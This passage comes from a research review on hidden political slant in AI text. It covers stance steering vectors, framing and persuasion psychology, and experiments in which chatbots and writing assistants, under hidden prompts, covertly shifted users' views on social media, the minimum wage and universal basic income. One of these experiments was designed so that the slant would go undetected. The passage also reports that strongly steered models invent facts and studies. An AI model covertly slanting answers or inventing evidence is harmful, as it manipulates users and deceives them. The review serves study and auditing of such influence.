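The same difficulty arises with evidence, formality and ambiguity. An answer that supports the increase but no longer cites an employment study gives a sceptical reader less reason to change their mind. If the answer is ambiguous, some readers may take it as support for the other side, which would shrink the average effect. A formal tone might make the chatbot seem more expert, or just more distant. Adarsh and colleagues could not test any of this because they had no readers. They had also dropped "persuasion" and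 "neutrality" from their list because the judge and the person agreed too little about them.

If readers of a steered answer do not change their views, the stance may have failed to persuade them, or weaker evidence may have cancelled its effect. Any change in their views may be partly due to the tone.

### Stronger steering, worse text

The loss of coherence that Bas and Novak found under stronger steering also affects summaries. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries written by 13 models. On Llama 3 8B, sentiment moved steadily with steering strength. Across all the models, strengths above about 2 in either direction substantially damaged the summaries.

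The models first invented facts that suited the steering, as Llama did with the quotations in Tam's study, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the target. Steering for sentiment produced more invented facts than steering for readability. Stance is probably more like sentiment in this respect, because an argument needs supporting claims. Larger models degraded less under strong steering.

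The two stages could affect readers in opposite ways. An invented study showing that a higher minimum wage does not eliminate jobs might persuade someone who does not check it, but a paragraph that repeats "fair wages" ten times probably would not. The steering strength that produces the clearest stance may therefore differ from the one that persuades most, and a fair test would have to report invented claims separately.

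Readers can notice steering well before the text breaks down. Diallo and colleagues collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people who read text steered towards six emotions. At moderate strengths, readers perceived more of the target emotion and the text stayed easy to understand. The effect was largest for disgust and fear, and very small for surprise. Automatic quality scores correlated well with the human ratings on average (0.78), but individual correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.99, so it is risky to trust an automatic score in a case where no one has checked it.

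A vector tuned on one kind of text may also have less effect on another. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors and found that their effects dropped significantly when the model wrote summaries or emails instead of answering the kind of prompt used to build the vectors. Combining up to four vectors made the text less coherent. An operator who used separate vectors to fix evidence, formality and ambiguity at once could expect the same problem.

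### Steered text and prompted text

Prompting did much less damage to the summaries than strong steering. Braun and colleagues found that steering gave more control than prompting in small models and about the same in larger ones. On Llama 3 1B, a prompt asking for optimism raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. Combining the two methods gave the most control for a given loss of quality.

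One reason for the difference is how strongly each method acts at each token. Heyman and Vandeputte (*Steer Like the LLM*, 2026) compared a model's activations with and without a prompt asking for a trait such as sycophancy. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while an ordinary steering vector applies the same strength at every token. They then trained a steering method to imitate the prompt by calculating a separate strength for each token.

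This closed most of the gap. On Llama 3.1 8B, with coherence matched to that of prompting, a simple difference-of-means vector scored 30 out of 100 for expressing the target traits, while prompting and the best version of the new method both scored 96. In a test of sycophancy on a smaller Llama model, steering brought the later layers' activations closer to those of the prompted model than rewording the prompt did. Results on following specific formatting instructions were more mixed. Steering therefore doesn't have to leave the marks that Adarsh and colleagues found, and a careful operator could produce text much like prompted text.

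Steering might produce better arguments than prompting. A prompted model may argue for a side it would not otherwise choose, whereas a steered model might choose that side when asked. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) partly tested whether this matters. They asked four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, moral and other contested questions several times each, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then debated one another, sometimes arguing for the side they had picked and sometimes against it.

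All four debaters won more often when they argued for the side they leaned toward. But when another model compared arguments by the same debater on the same question, it usually preferred the ones that went against the debater's leaning. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence.

Language models rather than people judged both comparisons. Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates, and GPT-5-chat compared the arguments. In debates, Haiku favoured the same answer to a question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that Haiku had its own leanings. If the debaters shared them, their preferred side could have won because Haiku already favoured it, not because they argued it better.

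The study also prompted its debaters instead of steering them. A steering vector might change which side a model picks without giving it the arguments that usually go with that side. Whether a steered model argues better than one told to take the same position is an open question, but the higher ratings for arguments against a model's leaning suggest that the steered model might argue worse.

### What a reader can and cannot tell apart

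Readers see a chatbot's words and the setting in which they appear, but not its activations. We therefore don't need an experiment to know that the same paragraph will be equally persuasive whether a steered or a prompted model wrote it, as long as people read it under the same conditions.

It can also be written as a formula. Let m(t) be the average support for a $15 minimum wage among people who have read text t, and P(t) the probability that the model produces that text. The effect of steering is then:

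effect = Σ [P_steered(t) − P_unsteered(t)] × m(t)

The sum runs over every text the model could write. Steering changes the probabilities, while m(t) depends only on the readers and the setting.

Suppose average support is 60 out of 100 after a one-sided answer in favour, 55 after a balanced answer and 54 after a garbled one. The unsteered model gives one-sided answers 10% of the time and balanced ones otherwise, so average support is 55.5. Steering changes the mix to 70% one-sided, 20% balanced and 10% garbled, which raises the average to 58.4. A prompt that produced 70% one-sided and 30% balanced answers would raise it to 58.5, which is slightly higher only because none of the answers are garbled.

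Steering could still matter more than this example suggests, because it may make it practical to produce different texts. An operator can adjust its strength in very small steps and might find a setting where the slant is too mild to notice, although a small change in strength does not always produce a small change in stance. The vector also stays active for every answer, including answers to questions the operator didn't anticipate. A user's message cannot remove the vector, though it can sometimes override a prompt, as Heyman and Vandeputte note.

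How hard the steering is to trace affects whether readers are warned and how long the operator can continue, but not how persuasive a given paragraph is. The slant still has to appear in the words, so a paired-prompt audit, which compares a model's answers to matched questions from opposing sides, could detect it without access to the activations.

This argument implies that experiments with prompted text are useful evidence about steering. If people have read prompted answers on the minimum wage and reported their views, the results can be used to estimate m(t) for texts of that kind. These estimates also apply to steered answers that match the prompted ones in stance, evidence, length and clarity. Researchers can check the match by having people rate both sets without knowing which answers were steered.

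They do not apply to steered answers that contradict themselves or invent sources more often than the prompted answers did. They may also overstate the effect of a mild slant if the prompted model had instructions to be as persuasive as possible. The setting also has to match, because readers who know a text was written to persuade may treat it differently from readers who think a neutral assistant wrote it.

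The inference is even less certain for conversations, because each reply from the user changes what the model writes next. The text in the formula then has to be the whole exchange, and a study of single answers cannot measure its effect. Such a study also cannot show what happens to someone who receives the same mild slant in hundreds of answers over a year.

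## How framing and argument change readers' opinions

A text can change a reader's opinion by supplying new reasons, or by making some of the reader's existing reasons seem more important. Psychologists and political scientists studied both long before chatbots existed, mostly with survey questions, news stories and campaign messages. Their results give a rough idea of how far one slanted answer about the minimum wage could move a reader, and which readers would resist it.

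### The same facts in different words

In *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, Druckman (2001) distinguishes two practices that researchers call "framing". Equivalence framing states the same facts in different words, such as "95% employment" and "5% unemployment". Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations, as when one candidate talks about the economy and another about foreign policy.

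*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the classic experiment on equivalence framing. Students imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. Of them, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes, with the outcomes given as deaths instead of lives saved. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

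Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by saying that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life saved or lost affects the judgement a little less than the one before. If the felt value of a number of lives were its square root, for example, saving 200 people would have a value of 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 would have a value of 8.2 (a third of 24.5), so the certain option would be more attractive. The felt loss would be 20 for 400 certain deaths and 16.3 for a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, so the gamble would be more attractive.

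In later experiments, the effect depended heavily on the setting. According to Druckman's review, the disease problem produces one of the strongest framing effects on record, and such effects tend to disappear when people have to give a reason for their choice. Druckman also ran the problem with party labels. With plain labels, 68% of students chose the certain option when they read about lives saved and 24% when they read about deaths, a gap of 44 points. When the certain option carried the name of the student's own party, the figures were 74% and 59%, a gap of 15 points. When it carried the opposing party's name, they were 29% and 18%. Under the "saved" wording, switching the party label changed the share of students who chose the certain option by 45 points, about three times the effect of the wording when that option carried their own party's name.

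### Different considerations brought forward

The standard reference on emphasis framing is *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997). Participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally, which treated it either as a matter of free speech or as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free speech story expressed more tolerance for the Klan. A second experiment, which used a simulated electronic news service instead of the broadcast, gave the same result.

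Druckman later tested the same contrast with newspaper articles and measured tolerance of the rally on a seven-point scale. Among people who read a *New York Times* article, those given the free speech version averaged 4.22 and those given the public safety version averaged 2.56. The difference of 1.66 points is large, about 0.7 SD. But each group had only 18 people, so the margin of error is about 1.6 points and the true effect could be close to zero.

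Stance steering mostly resembles emphasis framing. When Tam steered Llama's sentence about the minimum wage, the leftward version emphasized workers' earnings and the rightward version emphasized costs to families. These are different claims, and a reader can reasonably care about both. A steered answer could also use equivalence framing, such as "95% of low-paid workers would keep their jobs" instead of "5% would lose them." It can also go beyond framing by citing a study the reader had never heard of, which is new information to the reader whether or not the study exists.

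### Values and weights

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Theory*, describe an attitude as a weighted sum:

attitude = Σ (value × weight)

Each consideration has a value, which is how strongly it counts for or against something, and a weight, which is how much it matters to the person. For someone deciding whether the Klan should be allowed to march, free speech might count in favour (+1) and public safety against (−1). If the two matter equally, each has a weight of 0.5 and the person's attitude, which is the weighted sum, is 0. After a news story about free speech, the weights might be 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. The person now thinks free speech matters more here, but their view of what a march would do to public safety hasn't changed.

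With two considerations whose weights add up to 1, the arithmetic reduces to:

change in attitude = change in the first weight × (first value − second value)

In the Klan example this is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4. This calculation also shows why framing works best on people with mixed feelings. If someone thinks higher pay is a strong reason to raise the minimum wage (+1) and the likely effect on jobs is a mild one (+0.5), the same shift in weights changes their attitude by only 0.1.

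Even small shifts can show up in a survey. If −1 to +1 corresponds to a scale from 0 to 100, a person with evenly balanced views would produce the three-point difference in the earlier minimum-wage experiment by moving one weight from 0.50 to 0.53.

Persuasion, in the narrower sense some of these researchers use, changes the values instead. Suppose a reader learns of an employment study and now thinks job losses would be half as bad as they had feared. The value of that consideration goes from −1 to −0.5, and with equal weights the attitude rises from 0 to +0.25. A steered answer can change both weights and values. Leeper and Slothuus (2015) argue in *Can Citizens Be Framed?* that many apparent framing effects come more from a text's information than from its emphasis. If they are right, the loss of evidence that Adarsh and colleagues found in about half of their tests would remove much of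 a steered answer's effect on readers' opinions.

Researchers have also disagreed about how emphasis changes the weight readers give to different considerations. On one account, a frame makes an idea come to mind more easily, and people then use whatever comes to mind, which would leave them little defence against framing. Nelson and colleagues found that the news stories had not changed how easily the ideas of free speech and public order came to mind, but had changed how important people thought public order was. The experiment randomised the stories, not the importance ratings, so some participants may have formed an opinion about the rally first and adjusted their ratings to fit.

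Druckman takes this and related work as evidence that people handle frames competently, by consciously considering which reasons matter. That is only partly reassuring about hidden slant, because even careful readers can weigh only the reasons they know about, and an answer may leave out the best evidence for one side. Druckman notes that some scholars count influence through biased information as manipulation, but sets that standard aside because it is hard to define unbiased information.

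### What limits a frame

Most framing experiments show each person only one side. Sniderman and Theriault, whose work Druckman describes, showed some participants in a national survey both the free speech frame and the violence frame for an extremist rally. Each frame alone moved opinion. When people saw both, the effect disappeared and they relied on their general principles, so those who usually put freedom before order supported the rally.

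This happens only when the two sides are about equally good. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Chong and Druckman (2007) varied both the number and the strength of competing frames about an extremist rally and a plan to limit urban growth. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it, and competition changed framing effects without eliminating them. A chatbot's answer can therefore include both sides and still favour one. If it gives the best argument for a higher minimum wage and a weak one against, a reader will probably move towards supporting the increase, and may remember the answer as balanced.

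Evidence conflicts on whether knowledge makes people more or less susceptible to framing. Kinder and Sanders found that framing affirmative action differently had more effect on people who knew less about politics, presumably because better-informed people already had a frame of their own. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson, in a study of opinions on welfare that Druckman describes, found a stronger effect among people who were familiar with the arguments. They suggested that a frame can only add weight to a consideration already in someone's memory. Both findings could be true if knowing the arguments makes people more susceptible to framing and having a settled opinion makes them less so.

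People also reject frames that clash with their beliefs, and their opinions can move in the opposite direction. In an experiment by Gross that Druckman cites, participants read an article blaming the 1992 Los Angeles riots on the individuals involved. Those with little racial prejudice became more liberal on race and welfare, perhaps because they argued against the article in their heads.

The source of a frame may matter too. Druckman gave other participants the same Klan articles under the name of the *National Enquirer*, a tabloid that people in a pretest had judged not credible. Their average tolerance was almost the same after the free speech version (3.29) as after the public safety version (3.35). The contrast with the *New York Times* is striking but statistically weak, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.068 and fewer than 20 people in each group. If it holds, a chatbot's framing could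 change the opinions of people who trust it but have little effect on people who regard it as a toy or a company mouthpiece.

Finally, persuasive effects fade. In *Dynamic Public Opinion*, Chong and Druckman (2010) presented competing messages over days or weeks and found that most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of earlier messages had decayed. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomised the timing of a Texas governor's television advertisements and reported strong effects that soon disappeared. Unlike a single answer, an assistant that someone consults every day could renew a slant before its effect fades.

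### How large the effects are on average

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and a negligible effect on behaviour. In more realistic studies, where people saw competing frames, the effects were small.

By a common convention, a medium effect is about 0.5 standard deviations and a small one about 0.2. With the standard deviation of 25 points used earlier for opinions on the minimum wage, a medium effect is 12.5 points on a 100-point scale and a small one is 5. Many framing experiments, including the Klan studies, compare two opposing frames, whereas an experiment on stance steering would normally compare a slanted answer with the model's ordinary one. If the ordinary answer leaves readers about midway between the two opposing frames, the expected difference is half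 as large. Where people also hear the other side, that is roughly 2.5 points instead of 5.

The difference between attitudes and behaviour matters for elections, because someone may rate a $15 minimum wage three points higher after reading an answer and still vote as before.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided opinion change into two steps. A person must first receive a message, which means encountering and understanding it, and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages but accept fewer of those that conflict with their values, because they can recognize the conflict.

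The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once they have received it. The table applies this to an invented campaign against raising the minimum wage, aimed at people inclined to support an increase.

| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it if received | Persuaded by the campaign | Persuaded if everyone receives it |
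|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 80% | 16% | 80% |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The campaign has the most effect on people who pay a moderate amount of attention. Those who pay little attention would be easy to persuade, but the message seldom reaches them. A chatbot's answer, however, reaches anyone who asks it a question. In the extreme case, shown in the last column, the people who know least are the most affected. But they may also be the least likely to ask about the minimum wage, which would reduce the total effect.

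Zaller also argued that people resist an argument only if they recognise that it conflicts with their values, and that they often rely on a cue such as the speaker's party to do so. A voter who dislikes a politician can discount the politician's economic argument without understanding it. The party labels in Druckman's disease experiment had this sort of influence. A steered answer in an assistant's usual neutral voice gives the reader no such cue.

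### Recognising an attempt to persuade

In marketing research, *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) proposed that people learn over their lives what persuaders want and which tactics they use. Recognising a tactic changes its meaning. A compliment from a shop assistant seems friendly until the customer notices that the assistant is paid on commission. The customer may then discount the compliment, think worse of the assistant or leave. Friestad and Wright did not claim that people always resist, since a customer who sees through a sales pitch may still find it useful.

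Recognising an ulterior motive takes attention. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) studied flattery by sales staff and found that, when the motive was not obvious, people whose minds were partly occupied were less likely to suspect it. Someone who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage while writing an essay is in much the same position, because the chatbot has no visible stake in the question and the user is thinking about the essay.

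A hidden slant could therefore avoid both kinds of resistance, since the reader sees neither a party cue nor a motive. A label on the answer would counteract the slant by showing the reader both.

There are still good reasons to expect a weak effect. The participants in Gross's study rejected the article because of its content, and a committed opponent of the minimum wage can reject a chatbot's answer for the same reason, without suspecting that anyone steered it. Such readers may suspect a slant anyway. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of the 1982 massacre in Beirut, and each side thought the coverage was biased against it. People without strong views are the most likely to miss a slant and the easiest to persuade, but their new opinions may not last.

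A slant may have to be mild to go unnoticed, which can make it less persuasive overall. Suppose an openly one-sided essay moves readers who accept it by 10 points, but half of all readers recognise the motive and ignore it. The average effect is 5 points. A slant mild enough for 90% of readers to accept might move each of them by 3 points, for an average of 2.7. With other numbers, the mild slant would have the larger effect, so we can't tell from psychology alone which approach persuades more. Estimating the real figures requires experiments with AI-written text.

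### Why laboratory effects shrink outside the laboratory

By the 1950s, two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions about persuasion. In experiments, a single message often changed the opinions of a third to a half of the audience. Surveys of election campaigns found that hardly any voters changed their minds, about 5% in one well-known study of the 1940 presidential race. In *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change* (1959), the psychologist Carl Hovland argued that both groups were right about the situations they had studied.

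Hovland's main explanation was that an experimenter exposes everyone to the message, including people who disagree with it. In ordinary life, people mostly choose messages they already agree with, so their opinions have little room to change. If a speech would move opponents by 10 points but they make up only 5% of its audience, their movement shifts the audience's average by half a point.

Other differences also lead experiments to find more opinion change than surveys do. Experimenters usually measure opinions soon after the message, whereas a survey may come weeks later. They often choose topics on which people have no firm view, because a short message is unlikely to shift a deep conviction, while election surveys ask about deep convictions. Many of the early experiments took place in classrooms, where the teacher's authority lent weight to the message. Outside the classroom, people talk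 to family and friends who tend to share their original opinion.

Field experiments since then support Hovland's general point. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 of them in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. Some early contact changed preferences when researchers measured them immediately, but the change had faded by election day. Campaigns had more success in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Several American states have decided their minimum wage by ballot measure, so the minimum wage example is one of the more favourable cases for a persuader.

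Some of Hovland's reasons apply less strongly to a steered chatbot. People who avoid newspapers they disagree with may still put political questions to an assistant they believe is neutral, so self-selection limits their exposure less. The assistant may also have some of the authority that a teacher had in those classrooms. The other differences are as large as they were in 1959. A user who reads a slanted answer about the minimum wage in March may not vote until November, and before then will hear about the issue from colleagues, relatives, employers and both parties.

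## How far slanted AI text has moved people

Hidden slants in AI-written text have shifted people's opinions in several experiments, by between almost nothing and about half a point on a five-point scale. The size of the shift seems to depend largely on whether people encountered the text while writing an essay, while asking questions, or in passing during a conversation about something else. The researchers all slanted their models with prompts rather than steering vectors, so their results apply to stance steering only where a steered model would write similar text.

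### Writing with a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers used a hidden prompt to instruct the assistant to argue that social media is good for society with half of these people, and that it is bad with the other half.

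People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Their own views also shifted, which suggests that they weren't only accepting suggestions because it was easier than typing. When the researchers later asked for those views, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

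The control group had no assistant, so comparing either assistant group with it mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of having an assistant. The slant must still account for much of the result, because the two assistants differed only in the side they took and moved people in opposite directions.

Few people noticed the slant. Independent raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested took its assigned side. Yet only 10% of the people who agreed with that side, and 30% of those who disagreed, said that the suggestions were unbalanced.

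Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, later ran two more experiments with newer models. Dolan (2026) describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured the tests, and others read a list of the assistant's arguments before they wrote. On a five-point scale, people with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of its suggestions.

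The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the assistant, so the arguments can't explain the whole shift. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, or that the suggestions kept one side's points in their minds as they wrote. A chatbot's answer to a question is more like the list, so some of the half-point shift would probably not carry over to a chatbot that people consult rather than write with.

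The second test covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before the writing task. The opinions of people who wrote with a slanted assistant shifted in the direction of the slant, while the control group's did not change. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

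According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". Under the persuasion knowledge model, we would expect more resistance from people who had been told about the bias. Perhaps a general warning is too vague to help them resist, since it doesn't identify the arguments the assistant left out.

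### Asking a slanted chatbot

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied a situation closer to asking a chatbot about the minimum wage. They gave each of 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. The versions differed only in a hidden instruction, and participants did not learn which one they had until the end. Comparing the slanted versions with a neutral version of the same model avoids the problem with Jakesch's control group.

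In one task, participants discussed two obscure topics with the chatbot. One topic was usually supported by conservatives, such as covenant marriage, a legal form of marriage that is harder to end, and the other by liberals, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, which restricts trade in wildlife. Most people used the chatbot like a search engine, and about 81% of opening questions were "What is" followed by the topic.

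On the conservative topics, the liberal model reduced support in both parties, compared with the neutral model. The conservative model increased support among Democrats. Its coefficient in an ordinal logistic regression was 0.98, which means it multiplied the odds of a larger move in the conservative direction by e^0.98, or about 2.7. Each group had only about 50 people, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 5.4. Republicans did not move significantly further in that direction, probably because they already agreed.

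On the liberal topics, the conservative model lowered support in both parties, but the liberal model had no more effect than the neutral one, whose answers also moved people to the left. An experiment on stance steering could have the same problem, because it compares the effect of the steered answer with that of the ordinary answer, which may itself move people.

In the other task, each participant acted as a mayor, divided a budget among four services and asked the chatbot for feedback. After talking to the conservative model, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model added 5.0 points to education and took 6.6 from public safety. Nearly half of the participants asked for the chatbot's opinion in this task, so part of its influence came from advice they had requested.

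GPT-4 then labelled the budget conversations, and people checked a sample of its labels. The three versions did not differ significantly in their persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, but they differed clearly in emphasis. Security came up more in the conservative version, and fairness and equality came up more in the liberal one. This is emphasis framing, as in Tam's steered completions.

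Of the people who used a slanted model, 54% recognised that it was biased. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that these people's views moved any less than the others' did, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, because noticing the bias was not randomly assigned. For example, someone who asked more questions may have seen more of the slant, and so had more chances both to notice it and to be persuaded by it.

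### When nobody chose the slant

AI can make a text more persuasive even when nobody has told it to. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to write a paragraph about a political proposition. A model then wrote another version from the same person's rating, notes or draft, and the person could edit it. Other people read both versions without knowing their origin. The AI-assisted versions made the writers seem more politically extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and more informative, by 23.4 points.

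In the last of the five studies, 7,996 new readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. Each person read two human-written paragraphs, two AI-assisted ones and, as a control, one about an unrelated subject such as coral reefs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than the human-written ones on a scale from 0 to 100. That is about 0.06 SD, assuming the same 25-point SD used earlier for the minimum wage.

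The advantage was 2.87 points in pairs where the AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer a lot, and was not detectable where it had changed them little. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence that distortion makes AI text persuasive. However, they also found that AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some of the 2.87 points may reflect a weak human paragraph rather than distortion.

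Steered and unsteered answers from the same chatbot would both have this general advantage, so it would mostly cancel out in an experiment on steering. The exception would be if the vector also changed how confident or informative the text seemed.

### Open persuasion

The largest effects come from conversations in which a chatbot openly argues for one side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Further training made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made it up to 27% more persuasive. These methods increased persuasion more than tailoring messages to the individual or using a larger model did, but they also made the models' claims less accurate.

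*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders. Participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation about it that typically lasted 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. AI moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points, professional canvassers 6.9 and randomly chosen members of the public 4.7.

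The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

The AI no longer outperformed the coached debaters when the researchers held it to similar reply lengths and delays. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, whereas the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader's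 claims were inaccurate.

Stance steering is at a disadvantage in volume, because a mild slant changes which considerations an answer includes but may not make the answer longer or add claims. Adarsh and colleagues found that steering can even remove evidence.

Open persuasion can also affect behaviour. In another of these experiments, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

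The changes in political opinion also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also caution that paid participants will sit through a 14-minute political conversation that few people would choose to have.

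### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and image features and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After about four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups.

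The 1,422 people in the stealth group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The 1,106 people in the control group used the same chatbot without the instruction. The 632 people in the overt group did too until the final survey, when a chatbot openly argued against their view of UBI in a single conversation.

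Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot was to raise UBI only when a conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or poverty, to do so at most once, and to add only one or two sentences of argument. If a second model classified a mention in a reply's last paragraph as forced, the software deleted the paragraph before the user saw it. Participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

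Velez and colleagues picked universal basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm views about it, and it comes up easily in conversations about work and money.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by only 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069, so the result barely passed the preregistered one-sided test. The single overt conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the overt conversation would have changed the result by about 21 percentage points. The hidden instruction would have changed it by about one point, with a margin of error that includes no effect.

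The effect also did not build up over the eight weeks. The stealth group's opinions did not differ detectably from those of the others in any of the seven weekly surveys.

### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The simplest explanation is that most people hardly ever saw the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of UBI. The researchers then gave everyone in the experiment an economic news story and suggested questions about money and the economy. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention. UBI came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, or just over two conversations per person over the eight weeks.

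The average of 0.034 SD therefore includes many people whom the argument never reached. If the hidden instruction had no effect on them, then:

average effect = share reached × effect on those reached

The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side on UBI by 51 percentage points. Velez and colleagues used this share, 0.51, instead of 0.60 because some mentions of UBI did not argue the assigned side. The effect on those reached is then 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD.

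This is still only a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. If hidden arguments had worked as well as open ones whenever they reached someone, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD.

More exposure didn't change opinions more either. Velez and colleagues used conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade each person. Although the third of people with the most predicted chances went on to average 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, their opinions moved no further.

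One likely reason is that the stealth conversations contained less text about UBI, with a median of 54 words in sentences that named it, compared with 212 in the overt conversations. Also, people in the stealth group were asking about something else, so they had little reason to think the argument through or ask for more.

Timing probably matters too. The overt group answered the final questions right after their conversation, while someone in the stealth group might have seen a remark about UBI six weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to mention UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the figure for everyone.

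The overt effect is about ten times the stealth effect. Limited reach accounts for roughly a factor of two, and recency for perhaps another factor of two. The remaining factor of about 2.5 could come from the difference between a passing remark and a full argument. The recency estimate is the least certain, because its margin of error is about 0.1 SD and the people who discussed economics just before the survey may have been unusual in other ways.

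### A slanted answer on the topic people asked about

Before the UBI experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller one that resembles stance steering more closely. In July 2026, they randomly assigned each of their 4,423 users to a chatbot with one of two hidden instructions, which applied only when social media came up. One instruction was to argue that social media is good for mental health, leave out the harms and never reveal the lean. The other was to give both sides about equal weight. The researchers then paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot.

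Compared with the balanced chatbot, the favourable one moved people 0.168 SD towards its side on an index of five survey questions. Three weeks later, after the researchers had removed the instructions, a shift of 0.101 SD remained. After about nine weeks, the shift was 0.03 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The table shows the results for each question in SDs, where positive numbers mean movement towards the chatbot's side.

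| Survey statement | While the slant was active | Three weeks later | About nine weeks later |
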